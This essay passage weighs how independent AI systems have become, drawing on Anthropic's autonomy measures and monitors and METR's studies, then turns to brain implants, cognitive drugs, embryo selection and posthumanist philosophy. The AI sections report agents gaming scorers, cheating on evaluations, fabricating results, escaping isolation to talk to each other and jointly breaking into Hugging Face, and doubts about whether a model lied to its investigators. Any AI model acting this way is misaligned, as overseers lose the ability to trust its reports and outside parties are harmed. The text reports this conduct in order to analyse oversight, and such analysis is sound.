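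In August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it to use without human involvement.

Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. A version of Claude rated the work, and people then checked the results, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. A model was therefore rating its own contribution, and the records omit anything that nobody wrote down, such as a supervisor's spoken changes to a plan. But if Anthropic rated both months in the same way, modest errors are unlikely to explain the rise from 1 percent to 26 percent.

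"Leading" also requires much less than independence. A contractor leads the work on a new kitchen, but the owner decided to build it and can end the contract. In AI research, the owner's role includes judging what to try next. Anthropic tested this too, by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's judgment matched the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The test did not cover the choice of which project to start.

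METR's study of the speedup in Anthropic's AI development also describes AI mostly as an assistant. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish summarized METR as finding that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would matter more soon.

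METR estimates the longest tasks that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. Until 2026 this was probably the best-known evidence that AIs were getting more independent. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains why this measure failed for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that broke the rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had tested. The model could handle tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. Ignoring the rules of a test is also a form of independence, one the test wasn't designed to measure.

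An independent AI would also act without human approval. About 30,000 agents (AIs that carry out tasks by themselves) were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, Mint reports. People at Anthropic still set the goals, but they could not approve every action, so an automated monitor checked each one before the agent carried it out, usually within seconds. The monitor blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system goes through the records afterward and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

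### Agents that exceed their instructions

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly failed to follow human direction. In May, METR published a review of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by making up results or leaving a test environment, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

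The largest known case became public in July. OpenAI had been giving agents cybersecurity tests, some of which were impossible to pass, and had intended to isolate the agents from one another. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate, and that 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody realized for two months what the agents were doing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

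OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to a test. The investigators concluded that theft was not the main motive. They wrote, in a passage quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, that the attack seemed mostly aimed at "understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' work. The agents were looking for a way to make it accept solutions that did not work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for milder cases. In about one in 400 coding tasks taken from its employees' real work, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI said the model was too eager to finish the task and interpreted its instructions too generously.

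These findings bear on whether AIs would have a reason to act on a large scale. Nobody had given the agents an ambitious goal, and the investigators did not find that they had one. An ordinary assignment was enough to lead hundreds of agents into another company's computers. An agent trying to pass a test would normally stop once it passed, but if the test is impossible, it never reaches that point and can always try something more drastic.

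The agents also worked together, which made the attack larger than any could have managed alone. Some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is one expert's impression of how the agents behaved, and it doesn't account for the fact that they acted only on computers.

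### Robots, laboratories and data centers

Few machines are available for an AI to control directly. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, or fewer than one for every 700 workers worldwide. Factories installed 542,000 that year. Most industrial robots repeat a fixed motion, such as welding the same seam on one car after another.

Software has more freedom in automated laboratories, where it chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley ran for 17 days, and its researchers reported that it made most of the several dozen compounds it was aiming for. Outside chemists soon argued that none of the compounds was new and that the software had misidentified some of them. People had also built and stocked the laboratory.

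The largest physical change AI has caused so far is the construction of data centers. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centers, including those not used for AI, consumed about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world total. That is roughly 0.25 percent of all the energy people use. By this measure, AI has had little effect on the physical world, although nine doublings would bring data centers' energy use above humanity's current total.

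Money has not been the main obstacle. Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But investors expect a return and can stop funding projects, and power lines take years to build even when the money is available. The International Energy Agency estimated that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in rich countries. A large data center also needs thousands of construction workers and the consent of local officials. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a proposed data center that would have used the city's water. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a cooling system that needed much less water.

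For now, physical change happens at the speed of people and firms, as More expected. But counting robots understates how much an AI could do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defines the "powerful AI" he expects as a future system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, including ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people. Such a system could get things built without robots by paying people to build them.

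At present the law makes it harder for AI systems to act independently, because an AI can't own land or sign a contract in its own name. A person or company has to do so and is responsible for the result. This requirement protects people only if the person who signs has read what the AI drafted.

### The case for keeping human direction

If AIs still need people's money, permits and signatures, people can decide how much independence to give them. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, makes this argument about self-improving AIs and contends that human guidance of the process will be "more of a choice rather than an inevitability". Erden proposes building AI from separate parts arranged in levels, like a well-organized computer program. Understanding the whole system might take several specialists, as it does for an airliner. Most writers instead assume that self-improving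 AIs will be as opaque as today's neural networks, which consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read.

Erden's argument depends on a design that the leading companies have not adopted. Erden thought that existing methods could not drive a singularity, because a network loses old knowledge when it learns something new. Since then, AIs built with those methods have started to speed up AI research. If that continues, the self-improving systems will be opaque ones, which Erden's argument does not cover.

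In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes preventing independent AI by law. He defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only one or two of these can remain a tool. A program that excels at designing proteins but does nothing else does not threaten human control, and neither does a broad, clever assistant that waits for instructions. Governments would therefore need to restrict only systems that have all three.

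He proposes four measures:

- Companies would have to account for the computing power they use to train and run AI.
- Governments would set hard caps on that power.
- Developers would face strict liability for harm done by systems that combine all three properties, so a victim would not have to prove negligence.
- Regulation would get stricter as systems became more dangerous.

Only a handful of companies make specialized AI chips, so Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps through those companies, partly with security features in the chips. Caps on running AI, as well as on training it, would limit how fast it operates. This would also help people follow institutions that otherwise move too quickly.

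When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other properties. It has since grown quickly, which makes the plan more urgent but harder to carry out, because governments would now have to restrict systems that companies already rely on.

Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) instead outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a requirement that safety keep up with capability. The speed limit, the element most directly about independence, would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop more advanced ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day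 wait and delayed an early stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, little more than a month apart. At that pace, each model could still help build its immediate successor after a 14-day wait, but usually not after a 60-day wait. Neither wait would stop self-improvement, but the longer one would give people time to study a model before it helped build another.

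Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China, and welcomed a White House step toward setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterward that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even a written version would not cover factories, banks and laboratories, and it might allow an officer to approve a machine's recommendation with only ten seconds to read it.

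### Competition and convenience

The opposing view is that people will hand over control anyway, because keeping it would put them at too great a competitive disadvantage. Aguirre himself notes that companies hope to capture much of the world's $100 trillion in annual output by replacing human labor, and that governments fear a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. An organization that waits for a person to approve each step will usually be slower than one that doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also concedes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

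Anthropic's own conduct is good evidence for this view, since few AI companies have argued for caution so publicly. Amodei recommended a waiting period of at least 60 days for everyone, but his company adopted one of 14 days for itself. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals unless the law requires them to wait too. The company's progress was also already speeding up when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, but this is weak evidence because METR was measuring a trend that had begun a year earlier.

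The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic makes the problem worse, because it tries to stay ahead so that its safety practices will influence other companies, and this induces them to race too. Competition also restricts what outsiders can learn. McCandlish defended Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's report partly by arguing that the details would show other companies how to go faster.

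Voluntary restraint is fragile. If five companies each had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping their AIs under close human direction, the chance that all five would do so would be only 59 percent. In practice the chances are linked, because one company's defection gives the others a reason to follow. A law could change this, but Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that in September President Trump called fears about AI's risks a hoax and rejected new rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that two months later Representative Greg Casar argued that the plan from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was too weak. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed outlawing superintelligent AI permanently.

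People may also give up control because it is easier, even without a rival to worry about. In a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). But people can delegate a consequential task and still keep control of the outcome, as when someone asks an AI to draft an important letter but decides for themselves whether to send it.

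The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is better evidence. Three people had to make sense of more than 70,000 messages and files, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They judged that doing the analysis by hand in the time they had would have been "completely infeasible". They were some of the people most alert to the risks of relying on AI, but they would have learned much less without it. They wrote that they were not confident they would have noticed if the model had lied to them. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said that the AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning.

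Still, companies have taken back some control. After the attack, OpenAI slowed some of its research and paused some training. Anthropic postponed its next model, although no incident had forced it to. Governments have also restrained other technologies. Aguirre cites nuclear weapons and human genetic engineering. These precedents are only partly encouraging, because governments restricted human genetic engineering when no one was earning billions from it.

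Whether people can take work back from AI systems depends largely on whether they can still do it themselves. A newspaper that lets an AI lay out its pages can reverse that decision a week later, while it still has its layout staff. Ten years later, the staff will have retired and nobody will know how to use the old software. The evidence from 2026 makes it likely that people will stop directing AI systems step by step wherever speed is an advantage. It gives much less support to the claim that people will lose the ability to stop these systems, since most of this delegation is less than two years old and companies could still reverse it.

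### From present systems to far more capable ones

Anthropic's two measurements of the share of work that Claude leads fit many curves, so forecasts based on them vary widely. If the share rises by another 25 percentage points in six months, it will reach about 51 percent in February 2027. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve instead, on which the odds grow by a constant factor in each period. Going from 1 percent to 26 percent multiplies the odds by about 35, and doing so again gives about 92 percent. Even then, a person would have requested the work and would be supervising it. Moving from AL4 to AL5 requires companies to remove the supervisor, and whether they will can't be predicted from trends in ability.

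Observations of how AIs behave may not carry over to stronger ones either. Ryan Greenblatt, another of the Hugging Face investigators, had no strong reason to think that the AIs helping with the investigation would sabotage it, but he expected that this would probably change with future models. A system that could deceive its monitors perfectly would leave records similar to those of a system that couldn't deceive them at all. A low rate of blocked actions is therefore reassuring about weak systems but is little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

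The physical evidence is easier to project forward, because buildings and machines change more slowly than software. If a superintelligence appeared next year, it would start with roughly the robots, power lines and chip factories that exist now, and it would need people to build more. That would give people some time to respond, but perhaps less than the figures suggest, because better software could make existing robots much more useful, and a superintelligence might be very good at persuading people to do the remaining physical work.

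## Whether people will change themselves beyond understanding

So far, people have changed their machines much more than themselves. For self-modification to make the future incomprehensible, techniques would have to alter how people think and what they want, and many people would have to use them. The techniques that worked best in 2026 restored abilities that patients had lost to illness or injury, which is much easier than giving someone an ability no human has ever had.

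### Implants, drugs and brain maps

A brain-computer interface records electrical signals from the brain, usually from the areas that control movement, and software turns the signals into commands. In March 2026 China became the first country to approve an implanted interface for sale. According to IBTimes UK's *China Beats Elon Musk*, the device has eight electrodes that rest on the membrane around the brain, and it lets people with partial paralysis work a soft robotic glove. Its makers had tested it on 36 people. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports that a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial implant that summer.

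Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, places its electrodes inside the brain. More than 30 people had taken part in its studies by November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the late stage of testing that can support an application for approval. The company did not say how many people would join the trial (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

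The best results from brain implants roughly match what healthy people do with their hands. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the company's own figures. An able-bodied person using a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits of information per second on average. Several participants have reached that range, and one exceeded 10 in his first week. Others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining moving their fingers. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a separate study in which a paralyzed person typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6 percent of them wrong.

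An implant that lets people control a computer cursor is an enormous gain for someone who cannot move, but it would only give a healthy person another way to do what a mouse does. It also doesn't change its owner's thoughts or wishes. According to Vance in *The Merge*, Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient, loved the idea of becoming a cyborg, but he wanted to use the implant to play video games, send texts and be less of a burden on his family.

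Musk's larger ambition is for people to merge with AI. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter argues that a brain can absorb only so much, even through a direct link, so the artificial part of an augmented person would keep growing until the biological part was superfluous and the person had gradually become software. This would be a very deep change, but the current trials are not obviously early steps toward it, because their implants mostly carry commands out of the brain.

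More people use drugs than implants, and healthy people already take drugs to think better. *Beyond attention* cites an international survey in which 14 percent of respondents had done so in the past year, up from 5 percent in 2015. People chose whether to answer the survey, so drug users were probably overrepresented.

Drugs taken to improve cognition have small benefits in healthy adults. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled the results of earlier experiments. On average, modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, by 0.21. An improvement of 0.21 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Methylphenidate improved recall and sustained attention more, by a little over 0.4 standard deviations.

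Even these gains may not help much outside the laboratory. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025), 75 healthy students studied four short texts and took an exam on them the next day. Some took the drug before studying, some took it before the exam, and the rest got only placebos. Their average scores were 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 out of 72, respectively, and the differences were small enough to be chance. This is good evidence against a large effect, but with about 25 students in each group, the experiment would usually have missed an effect as small as the one Roberts and colleagues found.

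Nobody can yet copy a human mind. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. To run a person as software, scientists would also need to know things a wiring diagram leaves out, including how each cell responds to its inputs and how the connections change when the person learns something.

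If uploading ever worked, deep changes would become much easier, because someone could alter a copy of a mind, see what happened and try again. Each failed copy might be a person, which is a strong reason not to work this way. Uploading would therefore matter most among the techniques for modifying people, but it is also the furthest from working.

### Choosing embryos and editing genes

Parents can already buy a test that ranks their embryos by predicted intelligence. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, scores the embryos from a cycle of in vitro fertilization (IVF), and the parents choose which one to implant. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports the company's claim of a 14.3-point difference in predicted IQ between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten. Parents who skipped the test would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the gain from testing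 is half as large, or about 7 points. A 2019 study in the journal *Cell* estimated the gain at about 3 points.

The number of embryos matters a lot. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected gain from choosing the best embryo is

G = s × m

where s is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings, and m is how many standard deviations the best embryo in a batch typically lies above the average. For ten embryos m is 1.54, for three it is 0.85 and for two it is 0.56. The company's figures imply that s is about 4.6 points. Many couples get only two or three viable embryos per cycle, according to Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026). Even if the company is right, they would gain about 2.6 points with two embryos and 3.9 with three, and less if the chosen embryo failed to implant.

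Nucleus may not be right. In September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it can tell which embryo will be the smartest, and Nucleus said it would appeal. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* warns that such scores partly reflect where families live and how well off they are. Nucleus reduced this problem by testing its score on siblings, but all of them had European ancestry.

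Gains of this size would not make anyone hard to understand. Average scores on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the 20th century, and grandparents still understood why their grandchildren did things. With selection, parents also choose only among children they could have had anyway. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports an estimate of only hundreds of such children worldwide in 2025. About 2.8 percent of American babies are born through IVF, so if all of them gained 7 points, the average for their birth year would rise by 0.2 points.

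The philosopher David Pearce expects far more from biology than Hutter, who doubted that drugs or genetic engineering could start a singularity. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) accepts that the gains from changing embryos would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to build up. But he expects adults to edit their own genes, using software to design the edits. As they became more intelligent, they would design better edits, much as machines would improve themselves in an intelligence explosion. He predicts that the edits would also change people's senses, moods and motives.

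Pearce's own example shows how hard this would be. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene for a brain receptor, and the mice learned faster but also seemed to feel more pain. Pearce imagines a person who makes the same change and then edits a second gene to dull the pain. The second edit could also have side effects, and he admits that the number of things to consider would soon grow quickly. He also notes that proper long-term trials would take decades.

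So Hutter is probably right that this loop would be too slow to start a singularity, because an AI company can train and test a new model in months. Pearce's argument is more relevant to what could follow one. A superintelligence could predict many side effects before anyone tried an edit. But unless it could simulate a child's development, it would have to wait about 20 years to see how an edited child turned out as an adult. Edits to adults would show results sooner. The mouse example suggests how people might change themselves more deeply than they intended. Someone who wanted only a better memory could end up altering how pain feels, then how fear feels, to repair the effects of earlier edits.

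### What people want and what the law allows

Surveys suggest that most people would decline the more radical changes. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about a computer chip in the brain that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Thirteen percent thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, and 56 percent thought it would be a bad one. Twenty percent would want the chip themselves, and 78 percent would not. Respondents split almost evenly on editing a baby's genes to greatly reduce its risk of serious disease.

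People seem keener on helping their children compete. In 2023 Michelle Meyer and colleagues published a survey in which more than 6,800 Americans imagined that they were already having IVF and could get various services free and safely. Each service would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college by two percentage points. Thirty-eight percent said they would probably screen their embryos for this purpose and 28 percent that they would probably edit them, while 68 percent said they would probably use a test-preparation course that offered the same advantage. More than a quarter would therefore consider editing their child's genes for a very small advantage, though answering a survey didn't commit them to doing it.

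In a series of experiments from 2008, the psychologists Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked healthy young people which traits they would take a drug to improve. The subjects were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as how comfortable they felt around others, than traits like memory. This is reassuring, since changes to motives and feelings would do most to make people incomprehensible. But an advertisement presenting the drug as a way to be their true selves was enough to eliminate the difference in reluctance.

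Public attitudes also depend on more than how well an enhancement works. *Pills or Push-Ups?* reviews evidence that drugs improve thinking no more than sleep, exercise or computer training, and that the public finds drugs less acceptable. If an enhancement ever felt as ordinary as exercise, many objections to it might fade.

The law is strictest about changes that children would inherit. A 2020 review by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, five of those with possible exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison for creating the first gene-edited babies. Britain also forbids parents to select embryos for physical or cognitive traits, Exame reports, while American law leaves the choice mostly to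 parents and doctors. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine advises doctors not to score embryos for these traits yet, but in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, a Beverly Hills doctor who offers the scores says most patients who hear about the option want it.

Rules for adults are looser in practice. *The impact of neuroscience on society* explains that Ritalin and amphetamine are legally available only on prescription because people can become addicted to them. Students still get hold of these drugs. Brain surgery is much easier to control because it requires a hospital. Pearce expects governments to try to regulate personal gene editing, but considers their chances of success an open question. Their success would depend on how much equipment an edit requires, which a superintelligence might reduce to very little.

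Prohibitions also tend to weaken when a rival country drops them. If one country's enhanced engineers were clearly better than everyone else's, its rivals would face pressure to permit the same techniques. None of today's enhancements works well enough to create that pressure.

### Minds that no longer think in sentences

If people gained the ability to change themselves deeply and used it, whether the results would still count as human would depend on the definition. Most definitions list features that humans have, such as reason or a certain kind of body, and call a creature posthuman if it loses one. Roden rejects this approach. His "disconnection thesis" defines posthumans by their separation from the system of human society and technology.

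Roden starts from what he calls the Wide Human, the whole network of people and the things that they and their societies depend on, such as languages, legal codes, cities, phones and toothbrushes. A being is posthuman if technical changes have allowed it to leave this network and function on its own, or if it descends from such a being. By this definition, a thousand-year-old genius who still depends on dentists and banks is human. A self-sufficient colony of robots that aren't very intelligent could be posthuman, although Roden thinks it unlikely that beings with less than human ability would manage to leave the network.

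Disconnection is therefore different from incomprehensibility. A group could leave the network and still be easy to understand, like a family that moves to a remote island. But Roden also describes a change in how people think that could cause both.

Most human beliefs and desires, such as the belief that Lima is in Peru, can be expressed in a sentence. Roden imagines technology that lets several brains share rich, wordless patterns of thought directly. People who used it might need language less and less, until they or their descendants stopped forming beliefs that a sentence could state. They could not sign a lease or testify in court, and they would find it equally hard to explain themselves to us. This could happen even if they were no better than we are at solving problems.

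People already do some of their thinking without words, for example when a pianist improvises, but the pianist can still talk about the music afterward. Anyone who gave up language altogether could no longer use libraries or talk to neighbors who had not made the same change. A whole community might give up language if it no longer needed outsiders, but a few individuals living among ordinary people would have strong reasons to keep it, just as immigrants who speak one language at home usually learn another for work.

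Roden also allows for partial separation. Some wordless thinkers might keep enough language to converse with ordinary people and act as interpreters. They could probably tell us what the others were building and whether they meant us harm, but they might be unable to translate much of the reasoning.

Roden also argues that humans could in principle understand any posthuman. He thinks that humans have no fixed essence, and therefore no fixed limit to what they can understand. This doesn't seem to follow, because abilities can be limited without a fixed essence. No human essence prevents a person from jumping over a house, but nobody can do it. Roden gives a better reason in an earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, which is that people could connect themselves to technology that makes the strange minds accessible. This is a weaker claim than universality,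 because it doesn't show that people could understand posthumans without altering themselves.

Roden thinks this prospect puts people in a bind that he calls the posthuman impasse. Our technology might create posthumans, so we have a duty to judge whether their lives would be good or bad. Considering only the effects on humans would be irresponsible because the stakes are so high. But if posthumans were different enough from us, it seems we could not judge their lives at all.

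He responds to this problem by arguing that the character of a disconnection would emerge only as it happened, so nobody could work it out in advance. Once it had happened, people could observe the posthumans and begin to evaluate them. He concludes that we have an interest in producing posthumans or becoming posthuman ourselves, and in his abstract he openly prefers becoming posthuman to watching.

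This is a risky way to find out. Roden acknowledges that a disconnection could be very bad for humans, and by definition the posthumans would no longer need us, so we might have no way to correct a mistake. He replies that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, including the decision to give a technology up. That is true of the strictest rule, but his argument doesn't rule out moderate ones. A single volunteer who tried a reversible change under supervision could teach us something about altered minds without leaving the human network.

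### Values with no common measure

In *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future*, the neuroscientist and novelist Erik Hoel argues that if people changed enough, we could no longer judge them morally. The further minds move from ours, he writes, the less certain our judgments of good and bad become, until our ethics and theirs can't be compared. He asks what the murder of one individual would mean to a planet-wide mind, or to a digital being that can copy itself without limit, and considers the question as absurd as asking whether lions behave ethically.

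He proposes a two-part "Shakespeare Test" for deciding whether a future is still human. One part is whether a civilization still contains the things Shakespeare wrote about, such as lovers, enemies, parents and children. The other is whether its members could still appreciate the plays. If they could not, he thinks, something in human relationships must have changed beyond recognition.

The argument is strongest where the change affects what a person is. Our ideas about murder assume that death is permanent and that each victim is irreplaceable. Without those assumptions, it isn't clear how much of the wrong remains. But old moral ideas can still apply to strange cases when people know which facts those ideas depend on. If destroying one copy of a digital being erased only the ten minutes since its last backup, it would be closer to causing a blackout than to killing a person. If the copy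 had lived separately for 50 years, destroying it would be much closer to killing.

Hoel's examples also fit his argument unevenly. He fears that rich parents will select for intelligence, athletic ability and leadership at the expense of kindness, producing a class of gorgeous, arrogant predators. Such people might be cruel, but we could understand them, as audiences understand Shakespeare's Richard III. Hoel's other example is a group mind that forms when people link their brains ever more closely. He compares its creation to the murder of billions, because their separate experiences would merge into one stream. This is a moral judgment about a future that he says we cannot judge. He could reasonably reply that he is judging only the transition, which happens to people like us, and not the group mind's life afterward. People who feared such a future would therefore still have grounds for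 opposing the first steps toward it.

More modest changes would leave motives recognizable, and Hoel agrees. He writes that people could settle other planets, live for hundreds of years or even eliminate death, and still find something in Shakespeare. The fairies in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal, but we can understand why they quarrel over a child. A person with a perfect memory might hold grudges for longer and find it harder to grieve, but we know what grudges and grief are. Very long lives could change society in ways that are hard to predict, for example if nobody retired, but we could still understand people's reasons for what they did.

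Changes to motives and to the boundaries between minds therefore matter most for judgment. But changes to memory, health and lifespan are much closer to what people say they want and what researchers are trying to provide.

### Imagining a life and predicting it

In the 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul examines how people can choose an experience that will change them. Such experiences teach people something they could not have learned otherwise, and change what they care about. Having a first child is a common example. Paul also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say that life as a vampire is wonderful, and that no human could understand what it is like.

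Paul argues that people usually make big decisions by imagining each outcome and asking how much they would value it. That method fails for a transformative experience, because the person cannot imagine the outcome and doesn't know whether to judge it by their present preferences or by the ones they will have afterward. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally if they base the decision on something else, such as whether they want to discover who they would become.

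Researchers could still predict how people who had changed themselves would behave. A statistician can tell a childless woman how much less she is likely to sleep after having a baby, even though nobody can tell her what holding her own baby will feel like. Similarly, if 10,000 people had their capacity for jealousy removed, researchers could count their divorces, friendships and lawsuits ten years later and use the results to predict what would happen to others who made the same change. We might learn exactly how such people behave and still have no idea what love feels like to them.

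Roden's claim about prediction seems right only for the first volunteers, who would have no such statistics. Later generations would have plenty. So deep modification might make people unpredictable for a few decades, though they might remain unimaginable permanently.

Judging whether a change was good would be harder than predicting its effects, because the change can affect the evidence. Pearce hopes that controlling the brain's reward system will guarantee that any strange new experience is glorious. If he is right, every modified person will report being delighted. They would probably report the same if they had lost something important, because the change that removed it would also have removed any regret. Parents' testimony has a milder version of this problem, since people who have children usually come to value having them.

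### Change by small steps

Roden points out that a disconnection could take longer than a lifetime. Even if each generation altered itself so little that parents always understood their children, the first generation might not understand the last.

Even if each generation understands the next, the first may not understand the last. Children have always been able to talk to their grandparents, yet few English speakers today can read a page of *Beowulf*, which is about a thousand years old. If each generation understood 98 percent of the next one's ideas, with a random 2 percent lost at each step, then after 40 generations the first would understand 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent, of the last one's ideas. The number is only an illustration, but any steady loss eventually has the same effect.

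A student can learn to read *Beowulf*, which is about a thousand years old, in a year or two because the language has changed but human brains have stayed much the same. If people modified their brains, a later generation might hold a hundred ideas in mind at once when an earlier one could hold only a handful, and learning the language would not be enough. The earlier generation would have to rely on a chain of explanations, in which each generation simplified what it had heard for the one before. Schools already do something similar when a physicist explains an idea to a teacher, who explains it to a class of ten-year-olds, and the children learn something true but not enough to build a reactor.

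The last generation would understand the first more easily than the reverse, because it would have the first generation's books and films and be better able to make sense of them. Gradual change could therefore produce people who understood us very well but whom we could not understand.

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala argues that competition would lead people to change themselves, in small steps, into something inhuman. He starts with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's genetic material in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a new dish, and repeated the process. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations they had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because they no longer needed the parts that had helped them survive outside the dish.

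Sotala thinks that technology could do the same to people. Today nobody can rewrite their desires, merge with another mind or hand all their thinking over to a program, and these limits keep human nature roughly as it is. Once those limits are gone, someone on a bad day might adjust their brain to feel slightly happier, like the result and adjust it again. Others might remove whatever did not help them compete, and those who refused would fall behind. Nick Bostrom, whom Sotala quotes, suggests that endless, joyless work could be what succeeds in the end.

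The analogy is shaky because Spiegelman's experiment selected only for speed, while people choose partners, friends and governments for many reasons. One reader of the essay objected that human development had so far gone in the opposite direction, and Sotala himself mentions Bostrom's idea that a single world authority could control the competition, though he expects it to fail. The argument also gives little support to the claim that the future would be incomprehensible. Spiegelman's strands ended up far simpler than the virus he started with. A worker stripped of humor, family feeling and curiosity would be bleak and hard to imagine being, but anyone could explain what it did all day and why, and most people could easily judge it.

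Small steps would be more likely to produce incomprehensible people if competition rewarded adding abilities rather than removing old ones, but nobody knows which it would reward.

### People who stay as they are

Some people would almost certainly refuse to change. About 400,000 Amish people live in North America without cars or home computers of their own, and their numbers have roughly doubled every 20 years. They still understand the world around them. They know what a car is for, and many hire drivers. They show that a group can decline a technology for generations and prosper, although their neighbors have the same kind of brain, can explain anything the Amish ask about, and protect their right to live this way.

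Unmodified people might remain the majority for a long time. If the proportions in the Pew survey held, four people in five would refuse a brain chip. The modified minority would still have to win elections, persuade juries and sell things to everyone else, so they would have good reasons to make themselves understood. In Roden's terms, they would still belong to the human network. But if machines could supply them with everything they needed, they would no longer have those reasons to make themselves understood.

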